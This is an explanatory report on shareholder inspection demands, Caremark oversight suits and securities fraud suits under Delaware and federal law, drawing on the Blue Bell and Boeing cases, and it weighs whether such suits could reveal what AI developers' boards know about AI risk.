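# Shareholder Inspection Demands and Oversight Suits as Ways to Learn What Boards Know About AI Risk

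## The three legal routes from a shareholder to a company's internal documents

American securities rules require listed companies to publish their accounts and describe their main risks, but board minutes and the slides that managers show directors stay private. A shareholder has three legal routes to these documents: a demand to inspect the company's records, a suit on the company's behalf against directors who failed to oversee some risk, and a suit for securities fraud. Shareholders have mostly used these routes in disputes over ordinary corporate misconduct, such as kickbacks, money laundering or misleading accounts. In principle, they could also use them to learn what the board of an AI developer, or of a company that funds one, knows about the dangers of the developer's systems.

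### Why Delaware law usually governs

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the first two routes, wherever the company has its offices. This rule is the internal affairs doctrine, which covers relations among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its shareholders. The State of Delaware's *About Delaware's General Corporation Law* lists stockholders' rights and directors' fiduciary duties (the duties of people who manage other people's property) among the matters that the incorporating state's law governs. The doctrine doesn't cover labour law, competition law or securities disclosure, so a company with a Delaware charter must still follow federal law and the laws of the states where it does business.

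*Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, traces the doctrine to the 1860s, when nearly every corporation operated only in the state that had chartered it and the rule hardly needed defending. Then the railroads spread corporate business across state lines, and states began to compete for incorporation fees. New Jersey led until 1913, when its legislature tightened its corporate law and Delaware replaced it. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*, over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are now incorporated in Delaware, as are nearly 70% of the American companies that first sold shares to the public in 2025. Disputes over these companies' internal affairs usually go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a specialist business court without juries, and appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court.

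A stockholder named Grove tried to use California's inspection statute at Juul Labs, an e-cigarette maker with its main offices in California and a Delaware charter. Business Law Today's *Delaware versus California and Choice of Law* reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery held that inspection rights are an internal affair, so Grove had only the rights Delaware gives. A company can therefore change its shareholders' inspection rights by moving its charter to another state. A few well-known companies have left Delaware, though *Dormancy and Delaware* finds no substantial evidence of a general exodus. The note also describes the internal affairs doctrine as weaker than it once was. Courts now treat it as a presumption about which law to apply, and the US Supreme Court has never made it a constitutional rule.

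### From an event to a trial

The sequence usually starts with bad news. In October 2004 AmSouth Bancorporation, an Alabama bank holding company, agreed to pay $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its employees had not filed the suspicious-transaction reports that federal law requires. Two swindlers had run a Ponzi scheme through custodial accounts at one of AmSouth's Tennessee branches. Two shareholders, William and Sandra Stone, then sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court described these events in its ruling, *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006).

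After the event, a shareholder can make an inspection demand under Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law by writing to the company, stating a purpose, and describing the records wanted. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. Demands often took months to resolve, particularly when shareholders wanted emails and texts, according to *New Day, New Rules* by Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, three lawyers at Skadden, a firm that defends companies.

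The company then produces records, mostly formal board materials such as minutes and presentations. Holmes, Crough and colleagues explain in *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* that the company may restrict how the shareholder uses and shares these records, and may black out passages unrelated to the stated purpose. The records the Stones received included an anti-money-laundering policy that AmSouth's board had adopted in July 2003, four months before the bank learned that prosecutors were investigating it.

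Once they have the records, the shareholder's lawyers decide whether to file a derivative complaint. In a derivative suit, the shareholder asserts a claim that belongs to the company, usually against its directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company. The Stones, for example, sued fifteen present and former AmSouth directors. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation*, the plaintiff must have held shares at the time of the alleged wrong.

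The directors respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. The court dismissed the Stones' suit at this stage. If a suit survives, discovery begins. Each side can then compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and the plaintiff can obtain emails and working papers well beyond what an inspection usually yields. The board can still take back control of the case by appointing a special litigation committee of disinterested directors, who investigate and may recommend that the court dismiss the suit.

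Few derivative suits reach a verdict. One that did concerned the Walt Disney Company's hiring and dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, the plaintiffs filed their second amended complaint in January 2002, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss it in May 2003, and extensive discovery followed before a trial, which the directors won.

Settlement is more common than trial. Because the claim belongs to the whole company, the other shareholders must get notice and a judge must approve the terms. The best-known oversight ruling, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), concerned a settlement between shareholders and the board of a health care company that had paid out about $250 million after its employees allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The plaintiffs first sought money, by having the directors who were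 also officers give up stock options, but settled for board resolutions and a new compliance committee. Allen, who was then Chancellor (the court's presiding judge), warned that his account of the facts did not deserve the respect given to findings after a trial, because both sides wanted the deal approved and nobody had contested the record. The same caution applies to researchers who use settlement rulings to learn a board's history.

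### Why the plaintiff needs documents before discovery

The Caremark plaintiffs sued without waiting for company records. A grand jury indicted the company on August 4, 1994, and the original complaint is dated the next day. The plaintiffs amended it three times as further indictments and press reports came out. Delaware judges have since pushed shareholders hard to inspect records before suing, because of what a derivative complaint must contain.

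Delaware law gives a company's board control over its decisions, including whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongfully refused, or show that asking would have been futile because the board could not judge the matter fairly. Most plaintiffs in oversight cases try to show the latter, called demand futility, because they want to sue the same people they would otherwise have to ask.

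Montgomery-Reeves (2021), in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, set out the current test for the Delaware Supreme Court. The judge goes through the board one director at a time, with three questions:

1. Did this director gain a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does this director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does this director lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability?

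If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors in office when the plaintiff sues, the suit can go ahead without the board's consent. In that case, a pension fund sued Facebook's directors over the cost of an abandoned plan to reclassify the company's shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test* (2021) explains that the fund lost because it could not show that at least half the board was unable to judge the matter independently.

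Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 requires the plaintiff to meet this test with particular facts, not general accusations. This standard is much stricter than the one for ordinary civil complaints, and a derivative plaintiff has no right to discovery to help meet it. The plaintiff therefore has to describe in detail what the directors knew, and when, before having any power to compel them to disclose it. Press reports and indictments seldom describe what happened in a boardroom, so an inspection demand is the main lawful way to get those details.

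Delaware's courts intended shareholders to request records before suing. In a footnote to its 2003 Disney decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that an early request for records might have spared everyone much expensive procedure, and that it and the Delaware Supreme Court had repeatedly urged plaintiffs to make one. In Holmes and colleagues' reading, the judges seem to have hoped only that a little fact-finding beforehand would let shareholders work out whether a suit was worth bringing.

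Sometimes the documents support the directors. The Stones' complaint incorporated a report by the accounting firm KPMG on AmSouth's compliance program. The report described a compliance department with nineteen professionals, annual presentations to the board and quarterly oversight by the board's audit committee. Holland relied on it to reject the claim that the directors had done nothing. Plaintiffs have had less room to quote selectively since 2025, when Delaware's legislature amended Section 220 so that the records a company produces count as part of any later complaint on the same subject.

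When a complaint contains enough detail, the judge takes the detailed allegations as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and does not weigh evidence. A ruling that lets an oversight suit proceed therefore means only that the plaintiff's account, if true, would be enough to support the claim. It does not establish what the directors knew, even if it quotes board minutes at length.

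### The two forms of the oversight claim

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees. Allen read that decision narrowly in 1996. He reasoned that directors cannot inform themselves about a company without making sure some system brings them information, and that they could be liable for a sustained failure to try. Oversight suits have been called *Caremark* suits ever since, although Allen thought there was a very low probability that the Caremark directors had breached any duty.

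Ten years later Holland adopted the standard for the Delaware Supreme Court and divided it into two forms. In the first, the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls. In the second, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, which kept them from learning of problems that needed their attention. Plaintiffs usually argue the second form by pointing to red flags, which are warnings that the board received and ignored.

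Both forms require bad faith, meaning the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Delaware allows a company's charter to exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, which is the duty to inform themselves and act prudently. AmSouth had such a clause, as most large companies do. The clause cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, and Holland classed bad-faith failures of oversight as breaches of that duty. To establish demand futility by showing that half the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability for poor oversight, a plaintiff must therefore plead facts that suggest bad faith by each of those directors, so deciding who controls the suit is nearly the same as deciding whether the claim has merit.

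The test for oversight claims is deliberately demanding. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and thought a demanding test was probably good for shareholders because qualified people would otherwise hesitate to join boards. In the AmSouth case, the directors won even though federal regulators had found that the bank's program "lacked adequate board and management oversight" and nobody disputed that its controls had failed. They won because a system existed and the Stones conceded that no red flags had reached the board. More recently, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended oversight duties to corporate officers within their own areas of responsibility. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses that case.

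The claim is useful to a shareholder who wants to know about AI risk because of the kind of evidence a plaintiff needs. A plaintiff arguing the first form looks for years of minutes that never mention the subject. A plaintiff arguing the second looks for a warning in the papers sent to directors and for what the directors did about it.

### Securities fraud suits

The third route belongs to federal law, so the state of incorporation makes no difference to it. Under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the rule that implements it, Rule 10b-5, an investor must prove six things:

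- a false statement, or a misleading omission, about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor;
- scienter, which is intent to deceive or severe recklessness;
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- reliance on the statement;
- an economic loss;
- a causal link between the falsehood and that loss.

In a securities fraud suit, an investor sues for their own loss, usually as part of a class of people who traded in the same period, and any damages go to the investors instead of the company. Poor oversight supports such a claim only if someone also misled investors. Internal documents can show that what executives knew contradicted what the company told the market. But under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, plaintiffs ordinarily can't get discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so they must plead the fraud in detail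 from what they can find without it.

### The routes side by side

| Route | Who may use it | What they must show | Records it reaches | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection demand (Section 220, for Delaware companies) | A current shareholder | A proper purpose; for an investigation, a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing | Mainly formal board materials | The shareholder and their lawyers, usually under a confidentiality agreement; the public only if the contents surface in an unsealed court filing |
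| Derivative suit for failed oversight | A shareholder who held shares at the time of the alleged wrong and still does | Particular facts suggesting bad faith, and demand futility (or a wrongful refusal to sue) | After the motion to dismiss: emails, working papers and testimony | The parties and their lawyers; the public through unsealed filings, rulings and any trial |
| Securities fraud suit | An investor who bought or sold shares while a false statement affected the price | Detailed facts on the falsehood and on scienter, and later proof of all six elements | After the motion to dismiss: emails, working papers and testimony relevant to the statements | The parties and their lawyers; the public through unsealed filings, rulings and any trial |

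## The view that these suits reveal what boards knew, and the first Boeing case

Roy Shapira, a law professor at Reichman University in Israel, argues that inspection demands and oversight suits inform people well beyond a company's shareholders. After a disaster, outsiders know that a product killed people, but according to an article in ProMarket, the market often can't tell whether the cause was a rotten company culture or a one-off mistake. Directors have little reason to find out, since many hold stock and gain when managers put profit ahead of safety. *Max Oversight Duties* (Shapira 2023) says they have "strong incentives to remain ignorant" of such decisions, because a director who never heard about a danger can plausibly deny responsibility for it.

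For decades oversight suits revealed little about what boards knew, because plaintiffs had to show what directors knew without access to discovery. Shapira (2021), in *A New Caremark Era*, argues that this obstacle shrank around 2019 because Delaware's judges had become more willing to order inspections and to include more kinds of documents in them. Shapira attributes the revival of oversight suits at that time to these inspections, which shareholders request under "section 220". A shareholder with the documents can plead "how the board never even discussed a critical compliance issue", or how it knew of a problem and did nothing.

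Shapira expects two benefits. First, investors, journalists and business partners can use the facts in complaints and rulings to judge the people responsible, which helps where regulators and prosecutors have blind spots. Second, directors who expect a shareholder to read their minutes one day have a reason to ask about safety now and to make managers report bad news to them. The title of Rosen's (2021) favourable review of Shapira's article, *If It Is Discoverable, It May Count*, roughly describes this mechanism.

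### *Marchand v. Barnhill*

Shapira traces the trend to a case involving Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream manufacturer with a Delaware charter. In early 2015, the company had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can be fatal, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled every product, stopped production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted a private equity investment, which diluted its existing shareholders. According to a case brief by VanHofwegen on *Marchand v. Barnhill*, one of those shareholders, Jack Marchand, reviewed the company's books and records and sued the directors and two executives.

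The Delaware Supreme Court relied heavily on the board's minutes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the ruling, compared the complaint's account of what managers had learned with what the directors discussed.

| Date of board meeting | What managers had received | What the minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2014 | Two laboratory reports of listeria at the Oklahoma plant that month, after five positive tests in 2013 | Nothing on listeria |
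| 29 April 2014 | Further positive listeria tests, and three counts of coliform bacteria far above the legal limit | A brief discussion of plant operations, and a good report from Texas's environmental regulator |
| 30 September 2014 | More listeria results, in a year with ten positive tests | A remark that an outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Notice from the Texas health department of listeria in Blue Bell samples, and a positive company swab that same day | Nothing on listeria |
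| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall, begun two days before | The first discussion of the problem: an executive says federal and Texas inspectors are working on the recall |

The board then left the response to management. A month later, as the recall grew, it passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and his staff.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit. It reasoned that Blue Bell did have monitoring and reporting controls, and that Marchand was complaining that they had worked badly, which is no basis for an oversight claim. It also found that he was one director short of the eight he needed to show demand futility. The Supreme Court reversed on both points. It counted W.J. Rankin as the eighth director. He owed his whole career at the company to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building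 after Rankin.

Strine looked for an oversight system that reached the board itself. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to give directors safety reports. He reasoned that food safety was one of the central compliance issues for a company that made only ice cream, so these gaps supported an inference that the directors had consciously failed to try to set up such a system.

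Government inspectors had already recorded many problems at the plants, including condensation dripping into cartons and a spider's web near the ingredients. The shareholder inspection of the board minutes indicated that nobody had told the directors, and that the board knew almost nothing. But this conclusion rests on the absence of any record in the minutes. Directors may have talked about listeria by phone or over dinner without anyone writing it down, and at this stage of a case the court had to draw fair inferences in Marchand's favour.

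### The first Boeing case

Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, a much larger company. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both accidents a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, an automatic system meant to prevent stalls, which kept pushing the nose down. The grounding that followed lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion, not counting litigation.

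Pension funds from New York and Colorado asked to inspect Boeing's records and, after the inspection, sued thirteen directors and eight officers. Shapira reports that the inspection yielded more than 44,000 documents totaling 630,000 pages. That is far more than an inspection usually yields. He calls the footnote that discloses these figures the most important part of the court's decision.

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn decided the directors' motion to dismiss *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. As in *Marchand*, the ruling's account of the boardroom came from the plaintiffs, who backed it with documents they chose to cite.

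According to that account, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety before the first crash. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mainly financial, and the full board set aside no regular time for safety. Managers told directors about the MAX when they saw fit, in mostly favourable reports about production, sales and strategy. Employees could complain about safety inside the company, and a group of managers reviewed safety problems, but neither process was linked to the board.

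The emails and minutes from the months after the Lion Air crash were more damaging to the directors. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the crash roughly a week after it happened. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new system. The directors held their first call about the crash on 23 November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they considered a board investigation into the causes but put it off until the regulators had finished.

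The directors started to treat safety as a subject for their own meetings only after the Ethiopian Airlines crash the next month. Arthur Collins, a director, proposed by email that the board spend time on it. In April the board set up a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed and built its aircraft, and later that year it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee.

The records also contradicted a director's public statements. In 2019 David Calhoun, then the board's lead director and later chief executive, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the plane. He also said the board had met within a day of the second crash and recommended a grounding. Zurn concluded that each statement was false on the facts before her. She took the statements as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing, which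 supported an inference of bad faith.

Zurn let the suit proceed on both forms of the oversight claim. The first was that the directors had set up no system for learning about airplane safety. They answered that Boeing had a company-wide risk management process, that managers sometimes mentioned safety, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated the aircraft. Zurn held that occasional reports at management's discretion were not enough for a risk this central, and that a board can neglect its own duty even when the product satisfies its regulator on paper. The second theory treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag. The directors plainly knew about the crash, but as Shapira summarises the ruling, they focused on profitability and image rather than putting consumer safety first. Under either theory, a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability, which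 was enough for demand futility. Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers and a claim over the pay Muilenburg kept when he left.

The parties settled within months. JD Supra gives the sum as $237.5 million. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a client note from a law firm, lists the governance measures described in the settlement:

- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee;
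- at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety;
- an audit committee responsible for monitoring legal and regulatory compliance;
- separate people as chair and chief executive;
- safety as a standing item at every board meeting.

The settlement formalised some steps that Boeing had already taken. The board created the safety committee and split the two top jobs in 2019, about two years before Zurn ruled. Two fatal crashes and a grounded fleet would probably have produced those changes without any shareholder suit. The suit is more likely to have led to the commitment on directors' expertise.

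### What was already public

Support for the view that these suits reveal hidden facts depends on whether they uncovered facts nobody else had found. The Boeing case uncovered few such facts, though some were important.

Outsiders had worked out the engineering failure long before the ruling. In November 2018, two weeks after the Lion Air crash, the *Seattle Times* reported that American pilots had not known about the new system, MCAS. One pilot's only training for the MAX was little more than an hour on an iPad. In June 2019, a *New York Times* investigation described how Boeing had overhauled MCAS late in development without test pilots, engineers and regulators knowing. That September, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had underestimated how confusing the cockpit would become in an emergency.

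Congress and prosecutors had investigated Boeing's dealings with the FAA. A House committee gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records, nearly as many as the pension funds, and published a report in September 2020 that condemned both Boeing and the FAA. According to press coverage of the report that Shapira cites, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $200 million discount if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Zurn drew on these inquiries to describe how the planes failed.

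Even some information about the board was public. Boeing, like other listed companies, published the names and charters of its main board committees, which showed that none of them was responsible for safety. In May 2019 a *Washington Post* article on the board quoted a former director as recalling that safety "was just a given".

The inspection showed what had happened inside the board's meetings. Without the minutes and emails, outsiders could not have known that the board had no regular discussion of safety for years, that its first call after 189 deaths was optional, or that it considered an investigation and then, about two weeks before the second crash, postponed it. They also could not have checked Calhoun's version of events, which would have stood as the public record. Congress had comparable access to documents but published little of this, because it was investigating how Boeing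 designed the aircraft and how the FAA approved it. The directors, who are the whole subject of an oversight suit, were a side issue in that inquiry.

So Shapira's claim holds for directors' conduct but not for the hazard itself. A similar suit involving an AI developer would probably produce evidence of when the board first heard about a worrying test result and what it did next. It would be a poor way to discover that the model was dangerous, because such suits normally follow a visible failure.

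The information also came late. Zurn ruled two and a half years after the second crash and about ten months after the grounding ended, though a redacted complaint had made some of the material public earlier in 2021. Nobody outside the case has seen most of the 630,000 pages. The public saw only the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers thought would damage the defense and the judge thought relevant. Because the case settled so soon after the ruling, the directors never gave their account under oath in open court.

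Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion case brought by Meta's shareholders, which went to trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director ever to reach trial in Delaware. The parties settled on the second day.

### Whether the prospect of a suit changes boards

Shapira puts more weight on a case's influence than on its verdict. He points out that the Boeing case, which never reached trial, changed the advice law firms gave directors and the amount and tone of press coverage. His evidence is the firms' memos and the coverage itself, which show that directors received a stronger warning but not that they went on to ask better questions about safety. The best evidence that a board did change its habits comes from Boeing. When shareholders sued again over a door plug that came off in flight in January 2024, the record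 showed the safety committee and the other new structures in regular use, according to Debevoise, and the court dismissed the case.

Shapira himself raises some of the sharpest doubts. He worries that the Boeing ruling removed some of the law's protections against hindsight bias. A judge who reads old minutes after 346 deaths will find it hard to see an agenda about production schedules as normal, though it may have looked normal to the people at the meeting. He also thinks the ruling could discourage companies from fixing problems after a disaster. If creating a safety committee helps to prove that the board lacked one before, lawyers may advise against it. He fears too that boards will become needlessly confrontational with managers once a crisis starts. And he thinks the ruling let the officers off too easily, which is awkward for anyone who values these suits as a source of information,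 because managers at both Blue Bell and Boeing knew far more than the directors.

Stephen Bainbridge, another corporate law professor, objected the day after the ruling that it was too broad. He wrote that nearly every product carries safety warnings and nearly every production line is heavily regulated, so Zurn's approach left "every manufacturer vulnerable" to oversight claims. Shapira partly agrees, and says that all directors of manufacturing companies now arguably work in or near the zone of closer scrutiny.

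Five years later, that fear looks exaggerated. Shapira predicted that the trend would intensify, but Debevoise reports that courts refused to dismiss several suits in the two years after *Marchand* and have dismissed a run of them since 2023. The complaints that survived alleged in detail that directors had ignored signs of lawbreaking or of coming harm to the company. The firm advises boards on how to avoid such claims, so it has an interest in describing the standard as hard to meet, but the second Boeing dismissal supports its reading.

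Another weakness is that plaintiffs and defendants may both prefer to skip the inspection stage under some conditions, as Shapira (2021) finds in *Corporate Law, Retooled*. He calls this troubling and proposes ways to counter it, including changes to how courts choose the shareholder who leads a case. Public disclosure is a by-product of these suits and depends on a shareholder's lawyers finding the inspection worth their time.

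## The view that inspection demands and oversight suits had grown too costly

Shapira saw the 44,000 documents from Boeing as a breakthrough, but lawyers who defend companies thought an inspection on that scale resembled discovery without a lawsuit. Micheletti and colleagues compare demands for emails and texts to ordinary civil discovery and say, without giving figures, that expedited suits over records had come to burden the Court of Chancery's docket.

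Companies' complaint is understandable. A credible basis is a low standard, and Delaware lets someone with a handful of shares try to meet it, whereas Arizona's statute requires six months' ownership or more than 5% of the stock. After an accident, a company might therefore have to search its executives' messages at the request of a shareholder who hasn't yet shown that anyone did anything wrong. Its lawyers must read the results, and the other shareholders indirectly pay for the lawyers' time.

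Critics add that oversight suits turn bad outcomes into accusations of bad faith, and that companies tired of both would leave Delaware.

### How many inspection suits there were, and how long they took

Cox, Martin and Thomas (2020), three professors who on the whole favour inspection, provide the best count of inspection suits. In *The Paradox of Delaware's "Tools at Hand" Doctrine*, they coded all 699 inspection suits that the Court of Chancery listed against corporations from 2004 to 2018. They compared these with an earlier study that two of them had done of court files from 1981 to 1994. In the earlier period, most inspection suits sought only the list of shareholders, which is useful for a takeover or a contested vote.

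| | 1981–1994 | 2004–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Suits seeking books and records | 53 | 691 |
| Median time to resolve | About 3 months if the shareholder won, 9 if not | 193 days |
| Mean time to resolve | About 7 months if the shareholder won, 11 if not | 312 days |
| Mean pages the shareholder filed | About 90 | 182 |
| Mean pages the company filed | Just under 60 | 152 |

The number of suits rose about thirteenfold and each suit involved far more paper, which supports the companies' complaint about costs. But the suits didn't take noticeably longer, and most of the growth came before or around the start of the second period. Shareholders filed 49 inspection suits in 2004, 29 in 2009, 67 in 2014 and 62 in 2018. Delaware's judges had also spent years telling shareholders to inspect records before suing, so some of the increase was what the judges had asked for.

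These numbers leave out a lot of the burden. A Delaware defence lawyer told a 2018 conference, cited by Cox and colleagues, that a company that receives a demand usually produces some documents without a fight. Those demands leave no court record. The count also ends just before oversight suits revived in 2019, so it can't show how much the burden grew before the legislature acted. The earlier study put the cost of a books-and-records case below $50,000, but that was before companies had to search years of email.

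Cox and colleagues traced 133 later suits to the 699 inspection cases, a rate of 19%. Among cases in which the shareholder said they were investigating wrongdoing, the rate was 29% by one of their counts. A critic can reasonably say that most of these inspections led nowhere, while Cox and colleagues think the inspections weeded out weak claims before anyone filed them. The data fit both readings because a docket doesn't show why a shareholder gave up.

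The suits that did follow went fairly well for shareholders. Of the 81 in which the shareholder had won the inspection case and the final result is known, plaintiffs won or settled 42, lost 23 and dropped 16. According to the paper's abstract, suits after an inspection do better than suits without one, but the study did not include the second group for comparison, so its evidence does not establish this.

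### Who made inspections slow

Plaintiffs' lawyers accept that inspection suits became long and expensive, but blame the companies. An inspection suit is meant to decide quickly whether a shareholder may see some records. They say companies used it to fight over whether the suspected wrongdoing had happened, which the shareholder doesn't have to prove at that stage. One of these lawyers pointed out that the company's lawyers are paid by the hour, while the shareholder's lawyers usually cover their own costs and recover them only if a later suit succeeds.

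These lawyers are also an interested party, but the court files give them some support. The average number of pages companies filed grew faster than the average for shareholders. Where the files show who won, shareholders got documents in 125 cases and failed in 57. Another 465 cases ended without a public result, but experienced Delaware lawyers told Cox and colleagues that such cases generally end with the company handing over some documents. If so, companies often spent months resisting demands they eventually met at least in part.

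Delay could also win a case for the company. After the *New York Times* reported bribery at Walmart's Mexican subsidiary, one group of shareholders sued in Delaware, where the judge told them to inspect the company's records first. A second group sued in a federal court in Arkansas without doing so. The Arkansas judge waited for the Delaware inspection but eventually stopped waiting and dismissed the second group's suit because they hadn't shown demand futility. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this dismissal also barred the first group's suit, even though they had followed the Delaware judge's instruction. Cox and colleagues argue that the ruling gives companies a strong incentive to drag inspections out. They suggest making companies pay the shareholder's legal fees when they stall improperly, which would speed up inspections without reducing what a shareholder can see.

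### How often oversight suits survive

Ryan Philp, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Legal Dive that virtually no oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss from 1996 until 2019, when a handful began to. He credited the change to documents that shareholders obtained before suing. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues likewise write in *2024 Caremark Developments* that the Court of Chancery almost always dismissed such claims early on. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-‘Marchand’ Caselaw*, Delaware's courts issued nine opinions on oversight claims in the three years or so after the Blue Bell ruling and refused to dismiss in four.

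Four out of nine is a big change from almost zero, but nine opinions is a small sample, limited to suits that reached a ruling. All of these estimates come from firms that advise or defend boards and so gain if directors worry about being sued. Richards, Layton & Finger also helped draft the 2025 amendments. Still, *A New Caremark Era*, which welcomes these suits, describes the same shift, and anyone can check the opinions. Debevoise reports a run of dismissals since 2023, so the four-in-nine rate doesn't seem to have lasted.

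Shareholders whose suits survive a motion to dismiss are also still far from winning. When Meta's directors settled a suit over user privacy in July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) noted that no shareholder had ever won on the theory that a board had no oversight at all. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026, after more than a decade of litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the judge.

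Critics reply that a suit can be costly without producing a judgment. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, many directors would rather pay to settle than go through discovery, a point made in *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The first Boeing case settled within months of surviving dismissal. But a large settlement isn't by itself a sign of abuse, since directors also settle strong claims.

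### Hindsight

According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), almost every corporate fiasco now leads to an oversight suit. If that is right, the fiasco prompts the suit, and the plaintiff's lawyers look afterwards for a warning that the board ignored.

In the second Boeing case, the door plug blew out because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders then went through three years of board papers and found what they called dozens of red flags, including reports of supplier problems, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. Only someone who knows about the missing bolts would read a slide on inexperienced workers as a warning of exactly this accident.

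Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* reports that 95 pages of the complaint described routine reports and presentations to the board. Zurn held that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Directors have discretion over how to manage business risks, but they must obey the law.

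Both sides can use this ruling. It shows that a judge can recognize when a claim rests on hindsight before discovery begins. But it came more than two and a half years after the accident, and the complaint drew on material from Boeing's improved reporting system, because a board that hears about more problems leaves more records for a plaintiff to quote.

### Shiman's critique

Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that the supposed revolution in oversight law is "more rhetoric than reality". Boards have changed their practices because they believe the law requires more of them, but courts rarely hold directors liable. He calls this gap the "oversizing" of Caremark and discussed it again in a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

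This complaint differs from the one companies make. If Shiman is right, directors have little reason to fear a judgment, which weakens the claim that oversight law had become a serious threat to them. Most of the burden would be the money and time boards spend on reporting systems, legal advice and meetings to protect themselves from a threat they overestimate. Shapira would count some of the same spending as a success. Deciding between the two views requires knowing whether the extra reporting prevents harm, which a count of court rulings can't show.

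*Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) proposes dividing the doctrine into two duties. The first would cover business performance and operational risk. Directors would breach it if they were grossly negligent, but the usual charter clause would spare them from paying damages. The second would cover compliance with the law, whether or not that law was central to the business. Directors would breach it if their inattention to the monitoring process amounted to gross negligence. Suits over accidents in which nobody broke the law would probably become less attractive, while suits over ignored legal duties would become easier to bring.

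### The threat to leave Delaware

The 2025 amendments restricted inspection and, in the same bill, made it easier for controlling shareholders, who hold enough votes to dominate a company, to protect their deals from challenge. The sponsors mostly talked about keeping companies in Delaware. *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking* (Kahan and Rock, 2026) includes a statement from the bill's main sponsor, Senator Bryan Townsend, who cited the "urgency of the moment" and linked the bill to Delaware's reputation and to companies leaving the state. Representative Griffith warned that shareholders were already getting ballots on whether their companies should leave. Richards, Layton & Finger argued that Delaware needed the changes to remain the leading place to incorporate.

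A council of the state bar association normally drafts such amendments, and legislators pass them without much inquiry. In 2025 the state almost entirely bypassed that process. Kahan and Rock take no position on whether the changes were good law, and they acknowledge that someone might support the changes as the only way to stop an exodus.

The worry about companies leaving Delaware extended to three with large AI businesses. After the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, he moved SpaceX's charter to Texas in 2024, and Tesla followed that June. Meta was seen as a company that might also leave. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*, the law professor Carliss Chatman suggested that Meta might hope the threat of leaving would sway the court, or might want a bad ruling as a reason to go.

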